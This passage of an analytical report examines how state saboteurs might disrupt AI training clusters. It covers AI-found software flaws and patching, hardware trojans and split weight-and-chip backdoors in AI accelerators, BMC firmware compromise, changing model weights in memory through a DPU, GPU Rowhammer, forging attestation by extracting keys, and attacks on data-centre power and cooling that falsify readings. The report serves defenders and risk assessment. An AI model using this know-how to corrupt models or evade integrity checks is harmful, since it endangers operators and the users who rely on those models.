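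If he is right, keeping one model away from attackers achieves less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has estimated how far the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind those of the leading models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) reports that this estimate has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Also in 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The criminals who had the exploit planned to use it on a large scale.

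Anthropic tried to use the delay by giving defenders access first. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names NVIDIA, Broadcom, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners, so several of the companies that supply training clusters could search their own products for vulnerabilities early. More than 40 other organisations received access, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave security professionals three levels of access to its newer models.

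### Attackers or defenders?

An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it at once, while a defender has to test a fix and install it everywhere. For a flaw that has become public, the defender's exposure is roughly

exposure = day the patch is installed − day an attacker has a working exploit

An AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The credit rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit. An operator that slow would have been exposed for 83 days. Moody's used data from February 2026, so the figure predates Mythos Preview.

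Installing a patch as soon as it is released is sometimes too late. In October 2026 a researcher using AI found flaws in PHP, the programming language used by much of the web. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that a cloud provider saw an attempted attack four days before the patch was released.

However, a patch closes a flaw to everyone, including a state that has kept it secret for years. If AI raised the yearly chance of rediscovery from RAND's 5.7% to 50%, fewer than one in a hundred flaws would stay secret for 6.9 years. The 50% is hypothetical, but Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that others had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Attackers have also exploited few of the flaws that AI has found, 14 out of 1,061 according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just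 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026.

That evidence covers criminals better than states. Criminal groups usually attack many victims and get caught, whereas a saboteur can wait, and NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) notes that signs of an attack often surface months later. Carlini and colleagues expect that attackers might gain at first and defenders in the long run, as happened with earlier automated testing tools. Their forecast depends on operators installing the patches. Those who do so within days will probably be safer than before, while those who leave a cluster unpatched for months will be in more danger. States may also use their exploits sooner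 if they no longer expect them to last.

### Flaws in AI infrastructure

Three kinds of software deserve particular attention in a cluster:

- **GPU container tools.** A container packages a program with everything it needs and separates it from other programs on the same server. These tools connect the container to the server's GPUs, which requires high privileges, so a flaw in them could let a program escape and take over the server.
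- **Job schedulers.** A scheduler decides which program runs on which machines. Whoever controls it could stop jobs or start his own across the cluster.
- **Model-serving software.** It runs finished models and answers users' requests, often over the internet.

Help Net Security reports that researchers disclosed 212 flaws in serving software between January and August 2026. Nearly a quarter of them involved connections that required no login, or servers that an outsider could cause to make requests on their behalf. Such flaws can let an attacker get behind a firewall, use up GPU time or copy checkpoints. Attackers have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models, to take over its host computer and steal login credentials. Google had not seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure by the end of August.

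Serving software poses less danger to training if the operator keeps the two separate, but both run on Linux. Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers have patched these flaws. On a shared training server without the patch, a saboteur with a junior employee's password could have used such a chain to alter other people's training jobs.

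### Patching during a training run

Patching the kernel usually requires restarting the server, and in conventional training one missing server stops the whole run. The lost time is tolerable on its own, since stopping a cluster for two hours every week would take up about 1.2% of its computing time. The greater worry is that the patch breaks something or slightly changes the calculations in the middle of a run that has already taken months of work.

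Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that outages then hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies within a week. The causes were still unclear, but experts quoted in CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) suspect rushed patches. Training depends on kernels and network components, and one of these experts points out that emergency patches change both, often without full testing.

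Staged updates limit the damage from a bad patch. Meta's design for 100,000 GPUs already lets the other copies of the model continue while one recovers, and an operator could patch one copy at a time in the same way. With 20 copies and two hours for each, the update takes 40 hours and loses as much computing time as stopping the whole cluster for two hours, but a bad patch disables only a twentieth of the cluster. The operator can also patch spare servers first, test them on training steps with known results and swap them in, which loses almost no training time. The copies will run different versions for a while, so the operator has to check that the versions give similar enough results.

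Isolation gives the operator time to patch. If users' programs cannot reach the scheduler or the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), many flaws in those systems can wait for a planned shutdown, while firewalls and login servers need patches immediately. But an operator who relies on isolation has to maintain it inside the cluster too. Stuxnet needed the print spooler flaw only after it had reached the local network, where the computers trusted one another.

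## Tampering with chips, server boards and firmware

A server's hardware can be altered even if its operator has patched every program on it. The companies that design, build, ship and repair the server handle it out of the operator's sight. States have tampered with equipment in transit and sold booby-trapped devices through front companies. A report that China altered server boards at the factory is still disputed, and the only publicly known cases of malicious changes to a chip's own circuits come from research.

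| Stage | Who has access | What they could alter | How the owner might find it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Designers, suppliers of ready-made circuits and design software | Circuits | Design review, tests | Research |
| Fabrication | Foundry staff | Circuits and materials | Microscope images of sample chips | Research |
| Board assembly | Factories, component makers | Added or swapped parts, firmware | X-rays, comparison with a reference board | Disputed |
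| Sale and shipping | Distributors, carriers, customs | Added parts, firmware | Firmware checks on arrival | Documented |
| Installation and use | Contractors, administrators, intruders | Firmware, settings | Attestation, firmware copies | Documented on ordinary servers |
| Repair | Technicians, refurbishers | Any part of one machine | The same checks on return | Inferred |

### Chip design and fabrication

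A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Chip companies license ready-made circuits from other firms and use design software to turn a written description of the chip into a layout, which a foundry then manufactures. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) gives an untrusted employee and a modified design tool as examples of how a trojan could enter a design before manufacture.

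*FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrates the second route on a small AI accelerator. The researchers added a trojan circuit while the design software was generating code for the chip, and left the trained model unchanged. A counter activated the trojan, either periodically or permanently, and the trojan then altered the scores the accelerator uses to pick its answer. None of the checks in the design process caught it. On a real development board, accuracy fell as intended while speed hardly changed.

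A trigger makes a trojan hard to find by testing. If the trojan waits for one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion random values a second will need several hundred years to have a good chance of hitting it. *HAMLOCK* (2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker alters some of the model's weights and adds a circuit to the chip. The circuit is very small because it only has to compare a few bits. The attacker needs access to both the model and the chip.

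*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes a trojan that suits sabotage better. A malicious foundry or circuit supplier changes the chip's multiply-and-add units so that they wear out early. The chip passes its factory tests but starts making errors after it reaches the customer. An operator would probably mistake this for a manufacturing defect and return the chips.

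None of these studies altered a commercial AI chip. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupted models and planted backdoors as possible effects of GPU trojans, which is plausible but undemonstrated at that scale. A state would also have to act years before the training run it wants to sabotage, without knowing what software the chip will run. A foundry's customers sell the same chip worldwide, so a crude trojan would also affect the saboteur's own country.

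The most thorough way to look for a trojan destroys the chip. An examiner polishes or etches away one layer at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with those of a trusted chip. This works only for small numbers. If somebody had altered 1% of an operator's chips and the operator examined 20 at random, the chance of including a bad one would be

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

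or less than one in five. A change to the masks, the templates from which a foundry prints its chips, would be in every chip, so one sample would be enough. But then the operator has no trusted chip for comparison and needs the original design files, which chip companies do not normally hand out.

Some changes are hard to see even with the files. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a study of trojans in the standard building blocks of chips, cites earlier work on trojans that change only the doping, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. It also cites a 2023 contest between a team that altered chip designs and a team that looked for the changes in microscope images. The second team found 37 of 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the chip with the finest structures, which were still several times coarser than those in a current AI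 accelerator. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) describes using a laser to look for dormant trojans in a working chip, which leaves the chip intact.

### Board assembly and the Supermicro dispute

A server board carries hundreds of small components, so an extra one is easy to overlook. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives got factories in China to add a chip the size of a grain of rice to boards for Supermicro, an American server maker. According to the article, the boards reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and the chip was meant to take control of the server through its baseboard management controller (BMC).

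Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its report, which relied on 17 unnamed sources, and published a second report in 2021.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, even though many companies were supposedly affected and many researchers are eager to take one apart. This is strong evidence against the story, although such an implant is technically feasible and both sides could have had reasons for discretion. The reports may have grown out of real but different incidents, such as infected firmware. The reports are too weak to rely on as evidence that states implant chips at the factory.

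A buyer can X-ray a sample of boards and compare them with a reference board from another batch. Manufacturers often swap equivalent components when supplies run short, so many of the differences will be innocent, and someone has to explain each one.

### Interception and front companies

The best evidence of tampering in transit comes from an internal NSA newsletter of 2010, which Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. In it, an NSA manager describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets. Staff took them to a secret location, installed implants, repacked them and sent them on. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. One implant later sent a signal back to the NSA from inside Syria's state telecommunications company.

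The purpose was spying, but an implant that can copy traffic can often interrupt it too. Tamper-evident seals give limited protection against interceptors experienced at repacking boxes. Cisco later offered to ship equipment to addresses with no obvious link to the customer, so that interceptors would not know which box to open. That hardly works for a cluster, because the destination of thousands of GPU servers is widely known. The operator can instead read out each machine's firmware on arrival and compare it with a copy obtained separately from the manufacturer, although this check would miss an added circuit that leaves the firmware unchanged.

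In the other documented case, the attacker supplied the devices itself. On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, most of them held by members of Hezbollah, the armed group and political party. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the operation.

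The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said BAC Consulting, a firm in Budapest, had made them under licence. According to press reports, BAC was a front for Israeli intelligence, which had hidden the explosive inside the battery packs. Reuters reported that Hezbollah put pagers through airport scanners and noticed nothing suspicious. Comparing one pager with another would not have revealed the tampering either, because they all came from the same source.

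A company that orders servers directly from an established manufacturer is much harder to fool in this way. Spare power supplies, cables and replacement drives are easier targets, because operators often buy them in a hurry from whichever distributor has stock.

### Why the management controller matters

An intruder can do most of what he could do by handling a server over a network instead, through the baseboard management controller (BMC), which operates beneath the operating system and its security software. He can replace firmware, load his own disk image and work on the server as if he were sitting in front of it, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026).

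Attackers have already used this access for sabotage. In 2021 researchers discovered iLOBleed, malware that infected the management firmware of HPE servers and wiped their disks. Spider's Web's *Twoje dane na wyciągnięcie kursora. Bo przyoszczędzili na serwerach* (2026) reports that the malware came back even after administrators reinstalled the operating system, and that HPE had fixed the flaw behind it four years earlier. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. The same method would work against a server that stores checkpoints, although the servers in this case had no special connection with AI.

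Management controllers are badly protected in general. The usual protocol for reaching them lets anyone ask for a scrambled form of the password before logging in and then guess at leisure. On newer Supermicro servers the factory password consists of ten capital letters, which gives

26^10 ≈ 141 trillion

possibilities. That looks like a lot, but eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour, by the estimate of the security company Lava. For an HPE server, which uses a shorter password of letters and digits, eight GPUs in Lava's laboratory needed 32 seconds. Lava also recovered the factory passwords of two machines at an American company that rents out GPU servers. It told the company the same day, and the company closed the gap.

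Estimates of the number of controllers reachable from the internet range from 36,872 (Lava) to more than 86,000 (HD Moore of the security company runZero, as reported by Spider's Web). A well-run training cluster keeps its controllers on a separate network and should have none exposed this way, so Moore's findings from inside company networks are more relevant. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that in 2026 Moore presented 123 flaws in products from eight vendors, which would let an intruder into roughly one in three controllers on internal networks without cracking a password. Some of these controllers were in machines with a million dollars' worth of GPUs. The sample consists of runZero's customers, and runZero sells tools for finding such devices, but it also released a free tool that operators can use to test the claim on their own networks.

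AMI's MegaRAC, the BMC software used by many manufacturers, had a flaw that let an attacker bypass the login. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to PurePC's *Hakerzy mogą zainfekować płyty główne serwerów Supermicro nieusuwalnymi wirusami*. CISA did not say who had exploited it or against whom, so the listing does not show that a state was responsible.

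PurePC describes how the security company Binarly bypassed the signature check on Supermicro boards without any signing key, leaked or otherwise. The check is meant to stop intruders from installing their own firmware. An update contains a table listing the regions the signature covers. Binarly found that an attacker could put his own table in front of the genuine one, so that the controller checked intact original code but still installed the altered parts. Supermicro had fixed a similar flaw in January 2025, and one of the new attacks bypassed that fix. Supermicro patched the new flaws too, but in January 2026 Binarly announced two more that also let an attacker install altered firmware.

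Firmware like this also makes repairs risky, since a repaired part or refurbished replacement may arrive with malicious code on it. Eclypsium's *AI is Critical Infrastructure* advises operators to check devices on arrival, periodically in use and again before disposal. Eclypsium sells such checks, but it is right that installing the latest firmware closes a flaw without showing whether someone has already exploited it.

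### Changing a model while it runs

Eclypsium also provided the most direct demonstration that access beneath the operating system can corrupt a model. In an experiment on an Nvidia platform, published on 29 October 2026, its researchers changed a model's weights in the server's memory in an attack that took less than a minute. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, describes the results. One altered model generated advice telling a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Another produced a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than it had before the change.

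The researchers used a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer on a card that handles a server's network traffic. Like other expansion cards, it can read and write the server's main memory without going through the main processor. In a conference talk, Lyakhov, an Eclypsium researcher, presented a way to bypass the start-up check of Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU and then attack its host's memory. Such an attack leaves the model file on disk intact, as fast16 did with program files, so the model file's signature remains valid.

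The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the BMC, and the operator must have switched off certain protections. Nvidia replied that strong memory access protections block the attack and that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry. Eclypsium does not really contradict this, since it says the protections depend on how operators configure them. Two independent experts who reviewed the work at CNN's request found it credible, and one called it fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks.

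Eclypsium has a commercial interest in alarming data centre operators, which is a reason to discount its language about the size of the threat more than its technical results. The experiment's larger limitation is that the researchers altered finished models that were answering questions, not models in training. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the company's example of a model nudged towards insecure code, which is also an attack on a model in use. During training, the weights change at every step and many machines hold copies of them, so a single altered copy would soon diverge from the others.

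### Flipping bits with software

Some memory chips have a physical weakness, called Rowhammer, that any program running on the device can exploit. Memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program opens one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge leaks from nearby rows until a bit flips. Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computers for more than a decade.

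Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000 for workstations, by repeatedly opening ("hammering") rows of memory. The card refreshes its memory about every 23 milliseconds, and they had to open a row at least 12,300 times in that interval to flip a bit. The memory has a defence that tracks the most frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows at a time, so they overwhelmed it by opening 17 or more. After hammering each of four memory banks for 30 hours, they had found eight bits that would flip.

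They then tried four of these bits on five image-recognition models. Two had almost no effect. The other two landed on the most important bit of a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format that the models used, a weight is normally

weight = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m / 1024)

where e is a number from 1 to 30 and m holds the finer digits. The top bit of e is worth 16, so switching it on multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and swamps everything else in the calculation. The accuracy of one model, ResNet50, fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, but eight attempts were usually enough.

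The attack worked only if the attacker shared the card with the victim and error correction was off. The victim's software also had to reuse freed memory at once, so that the attacker could get the model stored in a vulnerable part of memory. Error correction stores extra bits that let the card repair a single wrong bit, and switching it on slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. The same hammering flipped no bits on a laptop card or on Nvidia's A100, a data centre GPU with a different type of memory called HBM.

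Two other teams went further in 2026, using flipped bits in GPU memory to take over the whole host computer, according to a report quoted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026). The attacks required the IOMMU, which restricts the parts of main memory a device may access, to be off. The report says this is the default setting.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that error correction was a weaker defence than Nvidia had suggested. The attack hammered the rows next to its target much harder than the decoy rows used to evade the defence against hammering. On the A6000 this caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fell close together, and the card's error correction can repair only one. Two wrong bits normally crash the GPU, which happened about once an hour with error correction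 on. Three can go undetected because the card makes a false repair. After four days of preparation, the attack could take over the host in under two minutes.

None of the HBM cards tested showed any bit flips, and large training clusters mostly use accelerators with HBM. A company that trains its own models also doesn't normally share its GPUs with strangers. For now, Rowhammer is a greater danger to smaller firms that rent time on shared workstation cards. It could still matter in a large cluster if someone finds a hammering pattern that works on HBM, since a malicious software package would then be enough to run it from inside.

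### How attestation works

If a server's firmware is malicious, its reports about its own state can't be trusted. Attestation instead uses a protected part of a chip to send a signed report about the firmware and software that the machine started with.

1. **Device key.** The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, which is meant never to leave it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
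2. **Measured start-up.** Permanent code in the chip hashes the first piece of firmware before running it. That piece hashes the next one before handing over, and so on. The chip folds each hash into a running value, new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Code that runs later can add to this value but can't undo what is already in it.
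3. **Signed report.** The operator's checking server sends a random number. The chip signs the running value together with that number, which prevents an intruder from replaying an old report.
4. **Comparison.** The checking server verifies the signature and the certificate, then compares the running value with a list of expected values for approved firmware.

If a server's hashes do not match the list of expected values, the operator can keep the machine out of the cluster. NVIDIA recommends releasing a model's decryption keys to a server only after it passes this check. The check also catches firmware signed with a stolen key, since its hash will not be on the list.

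Attestation does not detect a flaw in the approved design, because the firmware still matches the approved list. Every server with the vulnerable version of MegaRAC would have passed. It also misses a hardware trojan, since the chip measures code and not its own circuits. The report covers only the start-up, so if an attacker changes the weights in memory an hour later, through a DPU or a Rowhammer attack, the next report will look the same as the last one. Many cheaper components cannot report on themselves and are missing from the report altogether.

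NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists further limits. The company's protected mode for AI is supposed to keep a data centre's own administrators from reading a model's weights. It does not cover physical attacks, side channels (signals such as power consumption that reveal secrets) or a compromised administrator of the attestation service. Whoever controls the list of expected values can add their own hash to it.

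### Recovering the attestation keys

Researchers showed in autumn 2025 that the exclusion of physical attacks matters. In two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, they put a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket and recorded the data passing to and from the processor. The processor encrypted this data, but the same value at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out the attestation key while the processor was using it to sign.

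WireTap worked on older Intel servers, and TEE.fail on newer ones from Intel and AMD. The equipment cost less than $1,000. An attacker who recovers a key can sign reports for a machine that has none of the promised protection. TEE.fail also used forged processor reports to undermine the guarantees of Nvidia's protected mode, in which the GPU depends on the processor beside it.

An attacker needs to open the server, fit the board and have administrator rights on the operating system. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products prevent physical attacks. That is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers on the internet, but less so for a training cluster, where a bribed technician has both kinds of access. Guards and cameras therefore protect the keys here more than cryptography does. An attacker can use a stolen key far from the server it came from, so an operator should accept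 reports only from keys that belong to machines in its own inventory, and should investigate any machine that goes offline without a known reason.

### The H20 dispute and location checks

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government had agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and demanded that it explain alleged backdoors in the chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

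Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer argued that hackers and hostile states could find a built-in kill switch and use it too. The company also has a commercial reason not to build one, because its foreign customers would leave if anybody discovered it.

China published no technical evidence, and it had a motive to deter buyers because it wants them to choose Chinese chips. Nvidia's denial is more credible, but outsiders can't confirm it. IAPS notes that secret designs make AI hardware difficult for independent researchers to study. Some Chinese buyers seem untroubled. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed partners in China had won contracts since 2022 with institutions that the United States links to the Chinese military. Some of the tenders specified Nvidia chips,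 though the records do not show what the winners delivered.

The American proposals were real. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, mainly to expose smuggling. One method relies on attestation. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures the time t until the answer arrives. No signal travels faster than light, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the distance to the chip is at most

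d = 300 × t / 2

kilometres, with t in milliseconds. A chip that answers a server in Tokyo within 4 milliseconds is no more than 600 kilometres away and can't be in Shanghai. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. If somebody has extracted the chip's key, a computer in Tokyo can give the answer while the chip is in Shanghai.

A function that only signs such answers cannot stop or alter a calculation, so "backdoor" is a loose term for it. In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own optional software that lets customers monitor where their chips are. China's worry makes more sense if the US government requires a version of this function, because a later firmware update could add a shutdown command to an existing channel. The chips' operators would then depend on the company that signs the firmware and on the government that can give that company orders.

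## Attacks on power and cooling through their control systems

A saboteur who takes over the industrial controllers that run a data centre's power and cooling can stop a training run without touching a server. States have attacked power grids this way, and France accuses Iran of attacking supermarket freezers the same way. Most of these attacks disrupted their victims for hours or days. To delay an AI company by years, a saboteur would have to destroy equipment that is slow to replace, above all large transformers.

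### From the grid to the chip and out again

A large data centre usually takes electricity from the grid at more than 100,000 volts. Transformers in the site's own substation reduce this to tens of thousands of volts, and smaller ones near the computer halls bring it down to a few hundred. At each stage, protective relays open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. If the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), essentially a bank of batteries, keeps the servers running until diesel generators start.

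Some training clusters have less protection against power loss. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Atlanta site has no generators or uninterruptible power supplies for its GPUs because the local grid is reliable enough. An attacker who opened the right breaker there would stop the GPUs at once.

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, water flows through metal plates pressed against the chips. A coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, passes the heat to a second loop of water. That loop carries it to chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, or to outdoor radiators with fans.

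Most of this equipment has a networked controller, and the companies that maintain it often want remote access. Arrangements vary, but these are typical:

| Equipment | What an intruder could change | Who may connect from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Breakers, relay settings | Grid company, equipment makers |
| UPS and batteries | Output, charging | Maker's monitoring service |
| Generators | Starting, stopping, connection to the site | Maintenance contractor |
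| Racks | Power limits, outlets | Server maker |
| Coolant distribution units | Pump speed, valves | Maker's technicians |
| Chillers and fans | Water temperature, on or off | Maker, building contractor |

A building management system usually lets staff run many of these controllers from one screen, which also gives an intruder one place from which to reach them all.

### When the cooling water slows down

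The water's rise in temperature depends on how much heat it takes up and how fast it flows:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (flow × specific heat)

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, about 4.19 kilojoules for water. A rack that gives off 130 kilowatts, cooled by 2 kilograms of water a second, warms the water by

130 ÷ (2 × 4.19) ≈ 15.5 °C

Water that enters the rack at 40 °C leaves at about 55 °C. If an intruder halves the flow, the temperature rise doubles to 31 °C, so the water leaves at 71 °C and the chips are even hotter. If the intruder stops the pumps and the rack holds 30 kilograms of water, the water warms by about one degree a second. Nobody could reach the rack in time, so the protection has to be automatic.

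Accelerators measure their own temperature and slow down when they get too hot, which engineers call throttling. A chip's power use depends roughly on its clock speed times the square of its voltage. If it lowers both by 20%, its power falls to

0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 0.51

of the original. The rack then gives off about half the heat, so half the flow is enough to hold the temperature, and the chips still run at 80% of their speed. Real chips save somewhat less because they also leak current and can't lower their voltage indefinitely.

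If throttling doesn't keep the chips cool enough, a shut-off circuit cuts the power at a higher temperature. An intruder in the cooling system normally can't change that shut-off temperature, though one who has also replaced the server's firmware might be able to. An attack on the cooling alone therefore usually deprives the operator of computing time without damaging the chips. The loss can still be large, since one throttled rack can slow the whole training run.

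Other methods are more likely to damage equipment. Water colder than the dew point makes moisture condense on pipes and electronics. Closing a valve abruptly sends a pressure wave through the pipes that can burst a joint. Repeated heating and cooling wears out solder. Nobody has publicly reported a state doing any of this to an AI cluster.

A subtle attack would also need to falsify readings, as the attack on Natanz did. The security company Claroty demonstrated in August 2026 that an attacker could make a Danfoss refrigeration controller switch off cooling while showing false temperatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. This deception would be harder in an AI cluster because every accelerator has its own temperature sensor, whose readings do not pass through the cooling controller. The operator can also check the flow with the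 same formula. If the cooling screen shows 2 kilograms a second but a separate thermometer shows the water warming by 31 °C, the true flow is about 1 kilogram a second.

### What earlier attacks physically achieved

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They used login details stolen months earlier to open circuit breakers through the companies' control software. They also overwrote the firmware of devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, and scheduled the companies' uninterruptible power supplies to switch off. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. The companies had to run parts of their networks manually for much longer.

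A year later, malware called Industroyer opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. It sent commands directly in the protocols that grid equipment uses, so nobody had to operate the control software. In 2020 the United States charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service over these and other attacks.

The attackers may have wanted to cause far more than an hour's blackout. Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that they also tried to disable protective relays, so that the equipment would be unprotected when operators hurried to restore power. That part of the attack failed because of a programming error. His reading fits the code, but the attackers' intent remains an inference.

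Triton, malware discovered in 2017, interfered with the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. This system is separate from the ordinary controls and shuts the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attackers were able to load their own code into the safety controllers partly because somebody had left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming. An error in the attack made the controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation then uncovered the malware. Nobody was hurt, and the attackers' final aim is unknown. In 2022 the United States published charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack.

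In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it out of step. Each time, the grid forced the rotor back into step, until parts broke off and the machine began to smoke. Data centres use generators of about this size for backup. Relays that check whether a generator is in step can prevent such damage, provided the attacker can't change their settings.

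Recent attacks on power plants have been more limited. In December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 renewable energy sites in Poland and disabled remote control at several, but electricity generation continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland's energy infrastructure*. Investigators linked the attack to a group connected with Russia. In July 2026 a British power plant reportedly stayed shut for four days after an attack blamed on hackers linked to Iran. The government said the plant was small and the wider system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026).

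### The French refrigerators

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, butchers and food plants. The controllers were connected to the internet so that contractors could monitor temperatures remotely, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Danfoss, which made many of them, said most were old models that no longer received security updates.

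The attackers used the freezers' ordinary defrost function, which warms them to melt the ice inside, normally for about two hours a day. Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026) reports that the attackers removed the time limit, raised the temperature to as much as 50 °C and switched off the alarms. Monitoring staff still noticed something wrong at one shop in Normandy, whose manager found his freezers at 40 °C. The official French report counts at least 15 fires.

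Estimates of the losses vary widely. The Normandy manager threw away €3,000 worth of food, while two shops in Alsace lost €270,000 between them. The total for all 700 sites would be about €2 million if each had lost as much as the Normandy shop, or about €95 million if each had lost the average of the two Alsace shops. The supermarket chain Intermarché spoke of tens of millions in one day, which is possible but hard to check.

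On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Libnanews' *Cyberattaque des frigos* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the evidence. The attackers reused infrastructure from earlier reconnaissance of industrial equipment, used methods and a search tool that the unit favours, and left traces of Farsi. A channel that France links to the unit was publicising the attack by 13 October. Prosecutors also said that some of the internet addresses led to devices in Iran.

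An impostor could fake the Farsi and the addresses fairly easily, so the reused infrastructure matters more, but outsiders can't examine it in full. Reuters says in *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, published in The Straits Times, that it could not establish exactly how France reached its conclusion. It also cites three unnamed people who said Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the attack at least two weeks earlier. Iran called the accusations baseless, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). Two pro-Russian groups had claimed the attack, but the only support Buzzarena's *On sait qui a piraté les congélateurs des supermarchés en France* gives for their claim is their reputation and interests.

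Iran is probably responsible for the October attack, though no court has ruled on it. A second wave in early November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries. The case for blaming Iran for that wave is weaker because the French report does not cover it.

The same report says the unit also attacked Schneider Electric controllers at small hydroelectric plants. Révolution Énergétique's *Des petites centrales hydroélectriques françaises victimes de cyberattaques attribuées à l'Iran* notes that the report calls the effects moderate and does not give the number of plants affected. Schneider also supplies data centres, so experience with its equipment could be useful for attacking them. The fires are less likely to recur in a data centre, because its cooling racks have no heaters for melting ice. An attacker would also first have to get into the operator's or a vendor's network, unless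 the controllers were on the internet, as they were in France.

### Chinese-made inverters and the American order

A state could ask a manufacturer to build in access instead of breaking into a controller. The main concern is inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current used by the grid. More data centres now have large on-site batteries, which need inverters, and a UPS also contains one.

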